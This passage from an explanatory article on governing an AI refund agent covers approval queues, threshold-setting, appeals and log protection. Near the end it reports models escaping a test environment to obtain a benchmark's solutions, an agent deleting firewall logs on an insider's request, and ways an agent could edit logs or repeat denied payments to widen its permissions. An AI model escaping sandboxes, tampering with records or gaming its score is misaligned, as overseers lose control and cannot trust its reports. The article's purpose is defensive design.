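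Careless approvals can also corrupt the record. Suppose the clerk rejects 4 of the agent's 300 proposals in the first six months, but only 1 of 300 in the next six because she has stopped opening the photos. Her approval rate rises from 98.7% to 99.7%. If the shop counts approvals as successes, the agent appears to have improved, and the shop may stop requiring her approval. AWS's safety score, which falls when operators reject an agent's proposals, has the same weakness. The shop should score the agent on what finance later finds out about the refunds, not on the clerk's approvals.

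The shop can measure the clerk separately by mixing 20 proposals known to be wrong into a month's queue, with the payment tool set to ignore them. The number she rejects shows whether approval is still worth $750 every six months. She should know that the shop does this. If she misses most of them, the cause may well be the length of the queue.

Better requests would also help, because a clerk who sees only "Allow this action?" has almost nothing to judge by. Surapani and colleagues want a request to show the exact action, the data involved, what influenced the agent and how much authority it has, and to offer choices such as approving once or narrowing the action. For a $300 refund, the clerk would see the order, the photo and the customer's message together, and could reduce the amount instead of only approving or refusing it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which users write reusable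 rules to allow an action, refuse it or ask, so they don't have to answer the same question every day. The six agencies would have other agents approve moderate-stakes actions and add a human for high-stakes ones. This would need less human attention, although agents that share a model may also share its mistakes.

### Who sets the thresholds

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent itself, should decide when it needs human approval. Within a company, several teams could make that decision. At the shop, finance should set the refund limits because it has to answer for the losses, and whoever is responsible for customer data should decide which records the agent can read. The team that runs the agent knows it best but also wants the higher limit, so it can argue for the increase, and somebody else should approve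 it.

The same issue arises when agents delegate work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to do a job without being able to judge whether another agent can be trusted with it. They suggest limiting which permissions an agent can pass on and, where necessary, having an outside party approve the transfer.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that can inform a decision and a role that carries the authority to make it. They apply this distinction to what an agent reads while it works. A trusted directory can supply the right address for a report, but it can't authorize sending the report to anyone else. Similarly, a good record can give finance a reason to raise the limit, but finance still has to raise it. Progent, one of the systems in their survey, works somewhat similarly, checking an agent's tool calls against a policy and requiring approval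 before the policy expands.

Narrowing access doesn't need as formal a process as widening it. If the software wrongly cuts the agent's refund limit from $200 to $50, a clerk has more refunds to approve until someone fixes it. The harm from wrongly narrowing access is closer to the harm from wrongly widening it when a delay is itself harmful, for instance if the agent orders medicine for a hospital. In that case, a bad score should send the work to a person immediately instead of just stopping it.

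Before the six months begin, the shop should also write down the score the agent needs and the higher limit it will get for reaching it. Otherwise, whoever wants the higher limit will say 98% is good enough, and someone else will say the target was 99%.

### Contesting a score

An outside operator can lose its business because of a wrong score, so it needs a way to object. Surapani and colleagues discuss objections to an agent's actions and to denials. A user should be able to find out who authorised what, on what basis, and which content influenced the result. If a system blocks an email because its recipient came from untrusted text, it should tell the user why and let them confirm the denial or approve the email once.

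They don't extend this to scores, but the same approach works there too. The operator would need to see which outcomes the score includes and, for each one, how much it counts, which version of the agent produced it and who judged it. The operator could then object that finance used last year's returns policy, or that the refund for the blender went wrong because the intake agent left out the replacement. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a case where a reliable agent carries out a malicious instruction from its user and is penalized for it. They want audits to separate the agent's own failures from malicious instructions. Someone other than the person who gave the original verdict should hear the objection. If it succeeds, the shop should recalculate the score and review the decisions that relied on the old one.

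Appeals can bias an agent's score upward, because operators only appeal unfavorable verdicts. Suppose finance marks 196 of an agent's 200 refunds as correct and 4 as wrong. One of the 4 was actually fine, and 3 of the 196 were actually wrong. The operator appeals and wins, so the agent's score rises from 98% to 98.5%. The true figure is 194 out of 200, or 97%, so correcting a real error made the score less accurate. To avoid this, finance can recheck a random sample of the favorable verdicts whenever it reopens unfavorable ones.

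During an appeal, the lower limit should stay in place for anything whose loss would seriously harm the shop, because the operator of a hijacked agent may sincerely believe that the score is wrong.

### Keeping the agent out of its own file

Once a score decides access, anyone who can change the log, or the policy that sets what each score allows, can obtain every permission the score unlocks. The six agencies therefore want agents to be unable to write to logs or change their own privileges. A human should review any agent's request to delete a log before it is carried out. In one of their examples, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent has permission to write almost anywhere, so it complies and destroys evidence without intending to hide anything.

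An agent may also try to improve its score by interfering with its evaluation. The Australian Signals Directorate's July statement followed a test in which OpenAI asked several models to complete a cybersecurity benchmark. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test, so this is weak evidence about how often a refund agent would try anything similar. It does show that a capable agent can try to complete a task by obtaining the answers. If the refund agent is instructed to keep its score above 95% and can edit the log, it could meet that target by changing the records.

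The process for changing permissions needs protection, as well as the permissions themselves. An attacker who controls the agent can make it attempt a forbidden payment every day until the denials look like a routine need. If software then widened the permission template automatically, the attacker would have changed the policy without editing it directly. Silverlock therefore sends such proposals to a person, who has to ask why a refund agent keeps trying to pay someone who made no purchase.
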